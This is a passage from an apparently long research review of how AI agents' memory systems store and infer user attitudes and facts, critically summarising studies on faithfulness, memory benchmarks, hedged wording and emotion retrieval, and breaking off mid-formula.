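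Nothing in the scripts called for these reactions. The researchers attribute them to contemporary attitudes the model absorbed from its training text, which were strong enough to override a scene written to be boring or disgusting. They report that this happened "frequently" but give no counts. The same problem could affect inferred states in general, because when an agent's record contains little about a topic, the model may fill the gap with an attitude common in its training text.

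The fixes worked, which is modest evidence that the model responds to explicit memories, but they also put part of the result into the script. The memory of boredom is the same in every condition, so it can't explain the difference between high and low pay. But the script also supplies opinions of the money, which people in the 1959 experiment formed for themselves. Low-paid participants receive two statements that the sum is small, and high-paid participants receive one that it is "very generous". Likewise, the script mentions a "dilemma" only to participants facing a hard choice between products.

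### Writing about a personal value

A further version of each experiment tested self-affirmation, the finding that people change their attitudes less after writing about a value that matters to them. In the early simulations, writing about a value increased attitude change, apparently because it made participants more alert to conflicts with their values. The researchers then set the values in advance, using rationality or logical thinking for the worm experiment and respect for authority and helpfulness for the other two.

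With these values, all three theory-based actors changed their attitudes less. But a participant who has just written about respect for authority already has a reason for doing what the experimenter asked. Matyas and colleagues acknowledge that the Festinger and Bem actors show this reduction only with values that suit the task. The Aronson actor shows it with any value, but its prompts explicitly tell the model to look for a recent affirmation and then decide whether the conflict still matters.

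The printed example of the Aronson actor shows that the theory's prediction can result from a doubtful inference. Sandra rated a blender and an art print equally and chose the print. The model inferred that this "conflicts with her self-concept of being rational". But choosing one of two equally good products isn't irrational, and her stored self-concept doesn't mention being rational. It describes a resilient, creative person who values her discernment and her community, and the program adds that she strives to feel competent and moral. The idea of rationality may come from the prompt, which includes a question about whether Sandra has acted in an "irrational" way.

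The chain nevertheless continued as the theory requires. Sandra had earlier written about spontaneity, so the model judged the conflict trivial and wrote that she still appreciated both products. Anyone looking only at that outcome would count it as a success for the theory.

### Tuning as part of the method

Matyas and colleagues defend the tuning as a core part of their method. Verbal theories leave out many of the conditions they depend on, and a researcher has to state those conditions to turn a theory into a working program. In their view, participants in the 1950s mostly trusted experimenters and accepted tedious work as a duty, so nobody needed to write those assumptions into the theory. A failed simulation therefore helps show what the theory takes for granted. The researchers did not try to recreate people from the 1950s because they expected current models to produce anachronisms.

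They describe the finished simulations as "demonstrations of mechanistic sufficiency rather than precise empirical fits", meaning that the mechanism can produce the effect under the stated conditions. They also point to the Minimal actor, whose failure suggests that the added steps, rather than the model alone, produce the effects.

This is a reasonable defence of the work as a study of theories, and the account of what went wrong is useful to anyone who builds on it. But the defence is not evidence that the inferred attitudes are faithful. If designers can keep adding memories until the behaviour comes out right, it may do so whatever attitudes are inferred. The Minimal actor's failure shows that some extra structure matters, but that structure need not include inferred attitudes, since the Bem actor succeeded without them.

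It is also unclear whether the failures come from hidden assumptions in the theories or from quirks of the model. Researchers could test this by running the untuned scripts with people today. If those people also treated the pegs as meditation and worried about the ethics of the worm, that would show that the theories depend on the attitudes of their time. If they were bored and disgusted instead, the failures would come from the model.

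Matyas and colleagues say that their results still need systematic robustness checks, such as rewording the prompts and removing steps from the chain. The reported standard errors measure only how much results vary between runs of the same design. A useful check would be to give each Festinger actor the attitudes inferred for a different participant. If the effects persisted, the content of the attitudes would be very unlikely to have produced them.

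The format of a character description can greatly affect an agent's behaviour. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They described the same payoff-maximising character in a plain paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. With GPT-5.2, pairs of agents given the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than pairs given the paragraph. The effect of format was similar with Claude Haiku 4.5, about half as large with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and almost absent with DeepSeek-V3.2.

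Changing how the agents saw the history of the game had much less effect, so the results are not equally sensitive to every detail. Ye and colleagues recommend matching the checks to the claim. An exploratory simulation needs only a few checks, but a claim about why an effect occurs should still hold when the character descriptions, the memory and the model change. The claim based on the attitude-change simulations is of this second kind, and it has not yet been checked in this way.

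### Judging the reasoning as well as the behaviour

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought*, argue that plausible behaviour is the wrong target for simulations of people. They describe a simulated town hall on flood insurance, for which they report no data. Agents representing coastal residents, rural residents, planners and low-income renters all settle on one subsidy plan. The agents mention "equity" and "resilience" but not the renters who might lose their homes. Each contribution sounds sensible, but the agents did not reach agreement by reasoning from their own positions.

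The paper proposes judging agents by "reasoning fidelity", which has three requirements. A reader should be able to trace how the agent reached a belief, the belief should change sensibly when circumstances change, and the agent should reuse pieces of reasoning across topics. A proposed evaluation called RECAP would start with interviews in which people explain their views. A language model would turn their answers into a graph of causes and effects, which evaluators would compare with the agent's graph. They would also check whether the agent's reasoning is consistent and how its beliefs respond to hypothetical changes.

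In a worked example about surveillance cameras, greater transparency lowers the probability that a person worries about privacy from 0.7 to 0.3, and the probability that they oppose the cameras from 0.7 to 0.2. A test like this comes close to testing responsiveness, but it changes a premise about the world rather than the agent's memories.

An unfaithful attitude could still satisfy the other parts of RECAP. Nigel's attitudes to tea and research studies can be traced to his memories and do not contradict each other, yet they go further than his record supports. An evaluation would also have to check whether each step follows from the one before.

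The human graphs need the same scrutiny, because a language model infers them too. In one example, an interviewer asks how surveillance might affect public safety, and the person replies that it can reduce crime "by aiding investigations with more transparency". The inferred graph runs from transparency to the crime rate to public safety. It leaves out surveillance, the subject of the question, so an agent that matched the graph perfectly would leave it out too.

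One objection to the proposal is that people often invent reasons after the fact, so an agent that does the same may be realistic. Li, Wu and colleagues reply that human excuses, however poor, still draw on a person's memories and values, whereas a language model can produce an excuse that draws on neither. Priya's excuse about the five dollars can at least be traced to the attitudes printed before it, but the printout cannot show whether she would have acted differently if those attitudes had been different.

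The position paper reports no results from RECAP. Several of the same researchers later compared models' inferences with people's own answers in *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025). In that study, a model using a reconstruction of the 2023 town's memory design did no better than the same model without it.

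## Evidence from checking stored statements against the record

One reader can mark a single trace such as Nigel's by hand. To check thousands of stored statements, researchers turn the same steps into a procedure. They split each statement into claims, find the relevant entries in the record for each claim, and have a person or a model judge whether those entries support it. The number of unsupported claims measures how much the memory system added beyond the record.

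To find what the system left out, the checker has to start from the record, list what a good memory should contain, and look for each item among the stored statements. Many published checks work in only one direction, either from the record to the stored statements or from the statements to the record.

A checker can also fail to find the right entries. In the office worker's case, a checker who used the same search as the agent would see only the three late arrivals and accept the statement "finds Dana unreliable".

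### Conversations with an answer key

Researchers can avoid that search by writing the conversations themselves, around a list of facts that a memory system should store. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) did this for 20 invented users who talk to an assistant over ten to twenty simulated years.

Each user starts with a stable background, current circumstances such as a job and state of health, and six to eight sets of preferences on subjects such as food, music and pets. A script changes the circumstances and preferences over time. In one event, a user named Martin meets a friend's golden retriever and comes to prefer the breed to Labradors. The researchers' program turns each event into a conversation and a list of the memory points that a system should record from it. Each point has a type and an importance weight, and a point that replaces an earlier one keeps the old version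 for comparison.

The conversations also contain traps, in which the assistant mentions a false memory that resembles a true one and the user doesn't confirm it. In one example, the assistant recalls support from the user's friends Linda and Mark. The user answers by thanking Linda and Joseph, but a memory system still stores Mark.

The medium version of the dataset has 30,073 turns of dialogue, 14,948 memory points and 3,467 questions. The long version has the same memory points and questions, but adds trivia and mathematics until each user's history reaches about a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Eight people checked 700 sessions of the medium version and judged 95.7% of the items correct, so a small part of the answer key is probably wrong.

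### Separate scores for storing, updating and answering

Earlier tests mostly asked questions after all the conversations had ended. A wrong answer in such a test could come from a memory that the system never stored, one that it failed to update, or a mistake in the answer itself. Chen and colleagues score these stages separately, with GPT-4o as the judge. For the first stage, extraction, the main formulas are

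$$\text{recall}=\frac{N_{\text{correct}}}{N_{\text{should}}},\qquad \text{weighted recall}=\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad \text{accuracy}=\frac{\sum_j s_j}{N_{\text{extract}}}$$

$N_{\text{should}}$ is the number of memory points in the answer key, $N_{\text{correct}}$ is the number the system stored correctly, and $N_{\text{extract}}$ is the total number of memories it stored. $w_i$ is the importance of point $i$. The score $s$ is 1 for a full match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for no match.

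Recall is a form of coverage, and accuracy is a form of precision in which a partly supported statement scores 0.5. This scoring is coarse. The statement that the worker values Dana's work, is annoyed by her lateness and suspects her of job-hunting has a precision of two in three, but it would score 0.5 here, the same as a statement with nine supported claims out of ten.

The extraction test has two more measures. Target precision is the accuracy of only those stored memories whose subjects appear in the answer key. False memory resistance is $N_{\text{miss}}/N_D$, where $N_D$ is the number of planted false memories and $N_{\text{miss}}$ is the number of these that the system did not store.

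For updating, the researchers divide the numbers of correct, wrong and missed updates each by the number of updates that should have happened. For question answering, they divide the numbers of correct, hallucinated and omitted answers each by the number of questions.

The table gives results for four products that developers use to add memory to a chatbot or agent, including two versions of one product, Mem0. Each cell gives the percentage for the medium dataset, then for the long one. Zep has no extraction scores because it offers no way to list the memories from a given session.

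| Measure | Mem0 | Mem0, graph version | Memobase | Supermemory | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 42.9 / 3.2 | 43.3 / 2.2 | 14.6 / 6.2 | 41.5 / 53.0 | – |
| Weighted recall | 65.0 / 11.9 | 65.5 / 10.8 | 25.9 / 14.7 | 64.8 / 70.7 | – |
| Accuracy | 60.9 / 46.0 | 61.9 / 41.3 | 32.3 / 25.6 | 60.8 / 29.7 | – |
| Target precision | 86.3 / 88.0 | 87.2 / 87.3 | 92.2 / 88.6 | 90.3 / 85.8 | – |
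| False memory resistance | 56.8 / 87.7 | 55.7 / 88.4 | 80.8 / 85.4 | 51.8 / 36.9 | – |
| Updates correct | 25.5 / 1.5 | 24.5 / 1.5 | 5.2 / 4.1 | 16.4 / 17.0 | 47.3 / 37.4 |
| Updates wrong | 0.5 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 0.0 | 0.6 / 0.4 | 1.2 / 0.6 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Updates missed | 74.0 / 98.5 | 75.2 / 98.4 | 94.3 / 95.4 | 82.5 / 82.4 | 52.3 / 62.1 |
| Answers correct | 53.0 / 28.1 | 54.7 / 32.4 | 35.3 / 33.6 | 54.1 / 53.8 | 55.5 / 50.2 |
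| Answers hallucinated | 19.2 / 17.3 | 19.3 / 21.8 | 30.0 / 29.5 | 22.2 / 22.2 | 21.9 / 22.5 |
| Answers omitted | 27.8 / 54.6 | 26.1 / 45.7 | 34.7 / 37.0 | 23.7 / 24.0 | 22.6 / 27.3 |

On the medium dataset, none of the systems scored on extraction stored even half of the memory points correctly. Weighted recall is higher, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the systems favour important memories. Part of the difference may come from half marks, which count only in the weighted measure.

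The gap between accuracy and target precision is harder to interpret. Mem0 stored 16,291 memories from the medium dataset. The 10,556 on subjects in the answer key averaged 86%, so the other 5,735 averaged about 14%. The same calculation gives about 11% for Supermemory. The systems may have invented most of what they stored outside the key, or GPT-4o may have marked down true statements because the key did not list them, even though its instructions allowed it to accept anything the dialogue supports. The eight annotators checked the answer key but not GPT-4o's marking, so the published figures are not enough to tell which happened.

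A system that stored nothing would score 100% on false memory resistance, so the score means little unless it is considered alongside recall. Mem0's score rises from 57% to 88% on the long dataset, where it stored only 2,433 memories.

### How early errors carry forward

Chen and colleagues say that updates were missed mainly because the systems had never stored the memories to be updated. On the medium dataset, Mem0 made only a quarter of the updates correctly, but about 98% of those that it neither missed nor left incomplete were right. The low rates of wrong updates are therefore unimpressive, because the systems made so few updates.

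The answers also depend on extraction. Between the medium and long datasets, Mem0's recall falls from 43% to 3%, and its share of correct answers falls from 53% to 28%. The share of correct answers would probably have fallen further if every question had been about something the user had mentioned. In 828 of the 3,467 questions (24%), the user never mentioned the relevant detail, so a system with an empty memory could answer correctly by saying that it doesn't know.

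Storing more memories was not enough to improve Supermemory's answers. Its recall was 12 points higher on the long dataset than on the medium one, but its answers were no better. It had stored 77,134 memories with an accuracy of 30%, and the useful ones may have been hard to find among the rest.

These comparisons suggest that early errors cause many of the later ones, but they do not show how many. To find out, someone would have to give each system a correct set of memories and measure how much its answers improve.

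Six of the nine authors work at MemTensor, a Shanghai company that develops its own memory system, MemOS. The November 2025 results in the table do not include MemOS. A later version of the paper adds it and lists MemOS, Supermemory and Zep as performing consistently better than the other systems across question types. The authors have published their code and data, so a competitor can repeat the test.

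### Stated preferences and hidden ones

Chen and colleagues sort memory points into three types. The 9,116 persona memories cover identity, interests, habits and beliefs, so they include preferences. The 4,550 event memories record experiences and plans. The 1,282 relationship memories include views of other people, and the office worker's opinion of Dana would belong there.

On the medium dataset, Mem0 captured 34% of persona memories, 30% of event memories and 28% of relationship memories. Supermemory captured 32%, 29% and 21%, respectively. Views of other people may therefore be somewhat harder to capture than facts about the user, but no score covers attitudes alone, because persona memories also include names and birth dates, and relationship memories also include who works with whom.

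The test also mostly covers preferences that the user states. In one example, a user says that a recent fascination with parrots has made them reconsider their earlier dislike, but the system stores "Dislikes parrots", which is clearly wrong. A system that passed every such test would be good at recording stated attitudes but might still be poor at inferring unstated ones.

*MemAudit* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing inference. Each of its 50 simulated users has 31 hidden characteristics, including skills, past events, and preferences such as a liking for blunt feedback. The users ask an assistant for help with tasks that could bring out these characteristics but never name them. One model then tries to reconstruct each characteristic from the assistant's stored memory, and another grades the result from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25.

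The five memory systems scored about 0.6 when the first model could read the whole store, and less when it saw only the five entries that a search returned. Comparing the two scores separates what a system failed to store from what it stored but could not find. The assistant completed nearly all the tasks even with no memory, so task completion is a poor measure of how well it understood the user. The systems handled stable preferences fairly well and one-off experiences less well.

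When a score is low, Ma and colleagues check whether the user ever revealed the characteristic. This matters for judging faithfulness because a faithful memory should not contain a preference that never came up. However, their scores measure only omissions, so a store with the right preference and ten invented ones could still get full marks.

### Two prompts for judging a digest

Some systems check a statement before they store it. *MEMOIR* (Anand, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes one that can write a digest of a session, which is a list of short factual sentences. The system uses two prompts to compare the digest with the original entries, then adds it to the memory without deleting those entries.

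The first prompt is worded as "a hallucination check, not a completeness check". The model must decide whether the entries state or directly imply everything in the digest. The second prompt begins "Your job is to FIND A FABRICATION", and the model must search hard for any claim that the entries do not support, "even indirectly". Both require a one-word verdict, and the program accepts the digest only if both verdicts are "faithful".

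Using two different prompts is sensible, since a judge told to look for a fault is less likely to accept a text just because it is fluent. In one case that Anand and colleagues describe, a digest had turned a stray mention of a painting into a separate factual claim. The judge accepted the digest under one prompt but rejected it under the fabrication prompt, so the program discarded it. Anand and colleagues publish no error rates for the two prompts.

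They do publish figures for a related check on merged memories, where the danger is losing facts. Three prompts ask whether a shorter entry preserves everything in the entries that it will replace. A separate model then audited 100 merges that had passed and found no lost facts, compared with losses in 18 of 100 merges made without the check. Even with no losses in 100, the true rate could be higher than zero. The highest rate $p$ that is compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

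$$(1-p)^{100}=0.05$$

which gives about 2.95%.

This result is only partly due to the judges, because the program also required each merged entry to keep enough of the original words. In one printed example, two of the three judges passed a merge of greetings and small talk that had dropped words such as "kids", "work" and "research", and only the word requirement stopped it. The auditor, Mistral-7B, was a fairly small model and may have missed some losses.

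Neither digest prompt is well suited to checking attitudes. If a digest of the three late arrivals includes "finds Dana unreliable", a judge that followed the fabrication prompt literally could pass it, because the arrivals support it indirectly. The first prompt is stricter because it requires a direct inference, but it too has no verdict between "faithful" and "unfaithful". The judge also gets only the entries behind the digest, so it can't take into account praise for Dana in an earlier session.

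### Errors with the right memory in view

Checking stored statements can miss errors that occur when the model uses them. In *Conversational Hallucination Drift*, Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya divide memory failures into commission, omission, distortion and confabulation. They tested a system running on the open model Qwen3-32B with 500 questions from LongMemEval. It answered 24.9% correctly, and three annotators labelled the results.

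Omission and confabulation differed most sharply. In cases of omission, the model reported that the search had not found the answer. Confabulation happened even when the correct answer was already in the prompt, so a better search would help with omission but not with confabulation.

### What ChatGPT stored about real users

Simulated users reveal what their designers planned for them to reveal, but Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined memories that ChatGPT had stored about real people. They recruited 80 regular users through a site for paid research participants. These users requested their data under European data-protection law and donated it. ChatGPT had stored 2,050 memories about 65 of them. The researchers found an explicit request to remember something in only 4% of cases.

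GPT-4o classified 52% of the memories as containing psychological information. Of these, 73% were about desires (including preferences), 16% about intentions, 14% about emotions and 11% about beliefs, with some memories in more than one category. These memories were not necessarily inferred, since people often tell a chatbot outright what they want.

As its main evidence of faithfulness, the study reports that 84% of the memories are "directly grounded in user context". This figure is based on the share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's history. It drops to 47% when the comparison covers only the message that triggered the memory. In a long enough history, most common words will appear somewhere, even if the user said nothing that supports the memory.

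A second measure comes closer to checking claims. GPT-4o rated how well each memory followed from the user's history:

| Rating | Share of memories |
|---|---|
| Directly stated, paraphrased or summarised | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

The last two rows total roughly 185 memories. In one case, a user asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana", which GPT-4o rated as weakly supported. The user may well like Nirvana, but could also have been looking for music for someone else.

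The figures could be wrong in either direction. GPT-4o rated some memories low because it could not see a file the user had uploaded, such as a CV. The history it used as evidence also included earlier memories, so one unsupported memory could make a later one look well supported. The ratings cover all the memories together, so the psychological ones could have been rated higher or lower than the rest.

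A memory can also become misleading after it is stored. One entry records that the user "has been feeling lonely at times". This may have been accurate when it was written, but a year later a model could still read it as a description of how the user feels now.

Users are poorly placed to notice such problems. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) compared participants' impressions of an AI companion with its internal records. The companion was designed to build up a model of each user over time, but the records showed that it discarded 73.6% of its observations and never changed its confidence scores. Half of the participants still credited it with understanding their interests. It may have understood them by other means, but the user model had not worked as designed.

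### Why attitudes are harder to check than facts

When a question has a known answer, people largely agree on what went wrong. A common measure of agreement is kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The three annotators in Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya's study reached 0.91, using a version of the formula for more than two annotators.

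Model judges can come close to this on claims about people. Sun and colleagues compared their judge, Claude Opus 4.7, with a person on 400 claims, and the two agreed on 89.75% of them. The sample contained 100 claims from each of the judge's four categories, so chance agreement was 25%, and kappa was $(0.8975-0.25)/0.75=0.863$. That is a good result, but only one person re-marked the claims, so it doesn't show how much people differ. The evidence for each claim was also just three short facts, and dozens of conflicting entries leave more room for disagreement.

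Agreement also doesn't show that the categories draw the line between supported and unsupported claims in the right place. Across the 12 models that Sun and colleagues tested, an average of 42% of claims went beyond the evidence. Claims one common-sense step away from what the user said counted as supported. If only restatements had counted as supported, the figure would have been 74%. The choice matters little for a name or a date but a great deal for attitudes, which users seldom state outright.

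A stretched attitude can also be easy to accept because it has an obvious source. *Remembered as Brief* compared chats in which a user mentioned in passing that they were anxious and hopeless with forms with the same chats without the remark. Without it, at most 5% of the notes mentioned anxiety, numbers or forms, so the remark clearly produced those mentions in the other notes. A judge looking for support would find the remark at once, but would still have to decide whether one remark justifies a lasting description.

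Judging prompts seldom help with that decision. In their accuracy prompt, Chen and colleagues tell GPT-4o to watch for differences in negation, quantities, times and subjects, but they don't mention certainty. In their recall prompt, they mention it only to take marks off a stored memory that says "might" or "probably" when the answer key is definite. Under these rules, a system can lose more marks for being too cautious than for being too sure.

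Having a model check its own claims is a poor substitute for an independent judge. When Sun and colleagues had each model audit its own answers, the small model Qwen3-8B marked 13% of its claims as unsupported, whereas the independent judge marked 49%. Across the 12 models, those that reported fewer unsupported claims tended to have more of them by the judge's count (a rank correlation of −0.60, although with so few models the true value could be close to zero). Self-checks were more useful for comparing claims by the same model. When one claim was supported and the other was not, the model's audit ranked them correctly between 58% and 83% of the time, depending on the model. A designer could therefore use a self-check to choose which inferred states to review first, but not to decide which model to trust.

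Some attitudes are easier to check if the researcher decides in advance what behaviour would count as evidence. The companion in *Where the Evidence Lives* described itself as sensitive to sound and as finding meaning in small things, and most participants accepted both descriptions. The record supported the description about sound, because the companion used words about sound five times as often as the participants did. Whether it found meaning in small things remained unresolved, because nobody had defined a behaviour that would confirm or contradict it.

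## Evidence from changing the memories or their wording

A check against the record can show that the memories support a state, but the model might have written the same state without them. If the office worker's agent likes Dana, the praise in its record could be the reason, or the model might make most characters like their colleagues. A test for responsiveness distinguishes these explanations by changing only one feature of the record and checking whether the state changes. It can also show whether the agent's actions change.

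In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents in a simulated world kept notes in memory files, and almost all of them discovered that throwing a rock hard enough produced extra building blocks. After the researchers erased every mention of this technique from one agent's files, it went from building six towers on average to two, the most its 12 starting blocks allow. Its scores on three other goals stayed the same, so the erasure had not damaged its memory in general.

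### Flat and hedged wordings

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) changed only the wording of a memory. A model had to decide what a user named Alice could access, and its prompt contained one remembered statement about her clearance. Alice was a "viewer", the lowest level, but every version of the statement presented her as an "admin", two levels higher. The model could grant a request, deny it, or escalate it if the clearance was too uncertain. The table gives the percentage of requests each model wrongly granted.

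| Remembered statement | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's clearance is admin | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| The same, credited to a user | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| Alice is probably an admin | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| Rumor has it that Alice is an admin | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Recorded as admin but never verified | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

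The same 81% recurs because every model acted on the flat statement whenever it made a difference, so the figure reflects the mix of requests. Naming a user as the source changed little, except with Haiku.

The models might have been biased toward granting requests, so Kwon also reversed the error, making Alice an admin whom the memory listed as a viewer. When the memory stated this without hedging, all three models tested denied every request that she was entitled to make. When the statement included "probably", Sonnet and Llama escalated instead, but GPT-4o mini still denied every request.

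Hedging with "probably", "may" or "might" worked much better than hearsay wording. Averaged over those three words, each model wrongly granted at most 13% of requests, compared with 27% to 54% over three hearsay wordings. "Reportedly" had no effect on four of the five models. The uncertainty never appeared in the reasons GPT-4o mini and Llama wrote for granting these requests, but it appeared in 18 of Sonnet's 19. A newer model, GPT-5.4, wrongly granted only 5% of requests based on hearsay.

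In a second task, the models decided whether to approve expenses using a remembered budget that was too high, and hedging the memory helped less. Without a hedge, each model wrongly approved 38% of requests. Adding "probably" left GPT-4o mini and Qwen at 38% but lowered the rate to 33% for Sonnet, 30% for Llama and 5% for Haiku. The effect of a hedge therefore depends on the decision as well as the model.

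### What consolidation did to casual remarks

In those tests, Kwon put the statements directly into the prompt. To test statements written by memory systems, Kwon gave casual remarks about Alice to Mem0, to LangMem (a similar product from LangChain), and to a store that keeps each message verbatim. By Kwon's count, Mem0 and LangMem turned every remark into a flat fact, while the verbatim store turned none. Mem0 removed the tentativeness from at least four of five remarks whichever of four models did the rewriting.

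These figures are less impressive than they seem. Kwon describes the remarks as hedged, but the printed ones are mostly informal. For example, Mem0 stored "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026" from a message that mentions a broken coffee machine and adds that "Alice made admin last Friday." The stored sentence sounds more official, but the original expressed no doubt. The result of the comparison with verbatim storage also follows from the scoring rule. An entry counts as a flat fact if it lacks words that show where the claim came from, such as "noted" or "user:", and the verbatim store puts "user:" before every message.

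In a smaller test, Kwon gave Zep, which stores facts as a network of linked entries, clearly tentative statements about 12 people. Zep never stored a "probably" statement as a certain fact, but it did so with "rumor has it" statements for 11 of the 12 people. It also kept the original messages, so a checker could have found the lost hedges, but a search might miss them. In the system Kwon used to compare texts, "Alice is probably an admin" was about as similar to the same claim without "probably" as a confident paraphrase was.

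Keeping the original words did not help much on its own, because a hedge in the record can protect an agent only if the model acts on it. With the verbatim store, Sonnet escalated the doubtful requests, but the other four models granted as many as they did when the memory was stated as flat fact.

### A remark that went out of date

Kwon also tested what happens when a true remark becomes false. In these longer conversations, someone mentions early on that Alice has become an admin, the talk moves to other subjects, and Alice later loses the role. When the same conversation included the correction, both products updated their memories and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When the change happened outside the conversation and nobody mentioned it, the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with Mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem.

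This case bears more on truth than on faithfulness, because the agent had good reason to believe something that was no longer true. Verbatim storage would not have supplied the missing correction either, and Kwon reports no verbatim result for this test. But consolidation can make the age of a claim harder to see. Mem0 stored an approximate date, while LangMem stored "last week", which becomes less accurate as time passes.

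Attitudes go out of date in the same way. If Dana has been punctual for months but the worker never records it, the attitude "is annoyed by Dana's lateness" will stay in memory and still match the record.

### A warning label and a second source

Kwon tested an obvious remedy, which is to leave the stored fact unchanged and add a note that the clearance was recorded earlier and never verified. In one test of the access task, the note reduced wrong grants from 77% to 18% with Sonnet and to 33% with Haiku, but only to 71% with Llama, and it made no difference with GPT-4o mini or Qwen. When the memory was correct, the note also led Haiku to escalate 74% of requests that it should have decided.

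Kwon suggests that models ignore the label because the sentence beside it still sounds confident. A confidence score stored next to an opinion might fail for the same reason, although BeliefMem's answers got worse when the scores were hidden.

A stronger instruction not to trust the memory stopped all the wrong grants, but only because the models escalated everything, even when the memory was right. When Kwon added a second source, a staff directory with the correct clearance, all three models tested made every decision correctly without escalating any. The directory was always right by design, so the test does not cover cases where both sources are unreliable.

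An agent could check an attitude against the source record, since there is no official directory to check it against. Before acting on "finds Dana unreliable", the agent could retrieve other entries about Dana, including those about her good work, and compare them with the stored statement. This would require a different search from the one that produced the statement, and consolidation would have to preserve the original entries.

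Changing how memories are written also helped. Kwon told the extraction model to keep any hedge and never to turn a tentative claim into a fact. The rate of wrong grants on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and the agent still acted on statements that were originally confident.

Kwon is an independent researcher working alone, and the experiments use small sets of hand-built scenarios, none of which involves an attitude. Most tests ran at temperature zero, a setting at which a model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The percentages therefore describe these scenarios exactly but do not estimate how often such errors happen in real use.

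### Prompts that forbid hedging

Matyas and colleagues' attitude prompt bans modal adverbs such as "probably". Modal words had the most effect of the hedges in Kwon's access task, which suggests that the ban could make agents act too firmly on attitudes with little support. An agent that "is probably annoyed with Dana" might ask her what happened, while one that "is annoyed with Dana" might complain to her manager. No published study appears to have tested this inference.

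The effect may not carry over to simulated participants. The models in the access task could escalate when unsure, but a simulated participant has to do something for the next two minutes. Hedges also mattered much less in the budget task. A direct test would run the same agents with and without the ban, using records that contain only weak evidence, and compare the agents' actions.

The wording of an attitude also makes no difference if the model ignores the attitude. Zhao and colleagues found that agents given both detailed records of past tasks and lessons distilled from them relied mostly on the records. In tests with Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, damaging the records usually lowered performance a lot, but damaging the lessons usually had little effect. An inferred attitude is more like a lesson than a record, so models may ignore it too.

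The two sets of results are compatible. In Kwon's tests, the stored sentence was the only information about Alice's clearance, so the model had to rely on it. In Zhao and colleagues' tasks, the agent could also learn from its current situation. An agent deciding what to say to Dana has both a list of attitudes and a summary of recent events, so its behaviour could follow either pattern.

### Whether a feeling stays with its event

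An agent can also remember the right feeling but attach it to the wrong event. In *Can Agents Relive Past Experiences?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for this using 8,030 Reddit comments that people had labelled with emotions. Each comment served as a memory, stored with its original text, a factual version without the emotional wording, and one of 11 emotion labels. For 1,103 of these memories, a model wrote a question about the event, and the program being tested had to find the right memory and give its emotion.

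| What the search compared | Right event | Right emotion | Right emotion, wrong event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 71.6% | 81.3% | 9.7% |
| Emotion | 4.4% | 28.7% | 24.2% |
| Facts and emotion together | 72.2% | 82.4% | 10.2% |
| Facts, with the emotion inferred afterwards | 71.6% | 63.7% | 10.2% |

When the search by emotion gave the right label, it was mostly for the wrong reason. Its score of 28.7% is also poor, because "admiration" was the correct answer to 272 of the questions and always giving that answer would have scored 24.7%. The search by facts had the same problem to a lesser degree. It retrieved the wrong event 313 times but still gave the right emotion in 107 of those cases, so checking only the emotion would have missed about a third of the search errors.

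The last row is the most relevant to inferred attitudes. The program found a memory, discarded its stored label, and inferred the emotion again from the text. This replaced 207 correct labels with wrong ones and corrected only 13 wrong ones. The program inferred emotions by comparing each text with typical examples, so a large language model might do better. The result still supports storing a feeling with its event when the record includes one.

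Xie and colleagues then replaced the event and the emotion separately before a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote its answer. When the prompt named the emotion in words, supplying the correct emotion raised the share of answers that expressed it from 29.4% to 32.9%. Supplying the correct event instead raised the share only to 29.9%, but it brought the answers closer to the original text than supplying the emotion did. The emotion in the answer therefore depended more on the emotion label than on the event. Similarly, a model told that the worker is angry with Dana might write an angry reply whatever Dana had done.

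These effects are small, and the measure is crude. An automatic classifier recognised the intended emotion in only a third of the answers, even with the correct event and emotion. The memories were also single comments by strangers with no shared history.

The study also paired emotional and neutral descriptions of the same fact, but only to choose training material. A model wrote both descriptions for 9,754 factual memories, and the researchers kept the 6,927 for which a classifier recognised the intended emotion in one and no emotion in the other. The pairs do not test memory, but they illustrate how little can be inferred from a bare fact about the feeling that went with it.

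### Keeping the memory and changing the question

In *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept the memory fixed and changed the question, the reverse of most intervention studies. They wanted to detect what they call false memory, which happens when an agent applies a lesson from past examples to a case where the lesson no longer holds.

In one test, the memory contained six film reviews with their correct labels, and every positive review carried the tag "[!]". The researchers then asked a small Llama model to label a negative review with the tag. The model would answer "negative" if it had learned to judge reviews, but "positive" if it had learned to look for the tag. They also asked about positive reviews without the tag, tweets instead of film reviews, and software versions after examples in which higher numbers meant older versions.

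Their method, FAME, doesn't wait for the answer. It looks at the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that the model computes internally while reading the prompt. For a memory set $M$ of $N$ examples and a changed question $q'$, it calculates the average shift

$$\Delta(q')=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[h(M_{-i}+q')-h(M_{-i}+q_i)\bigr]$$

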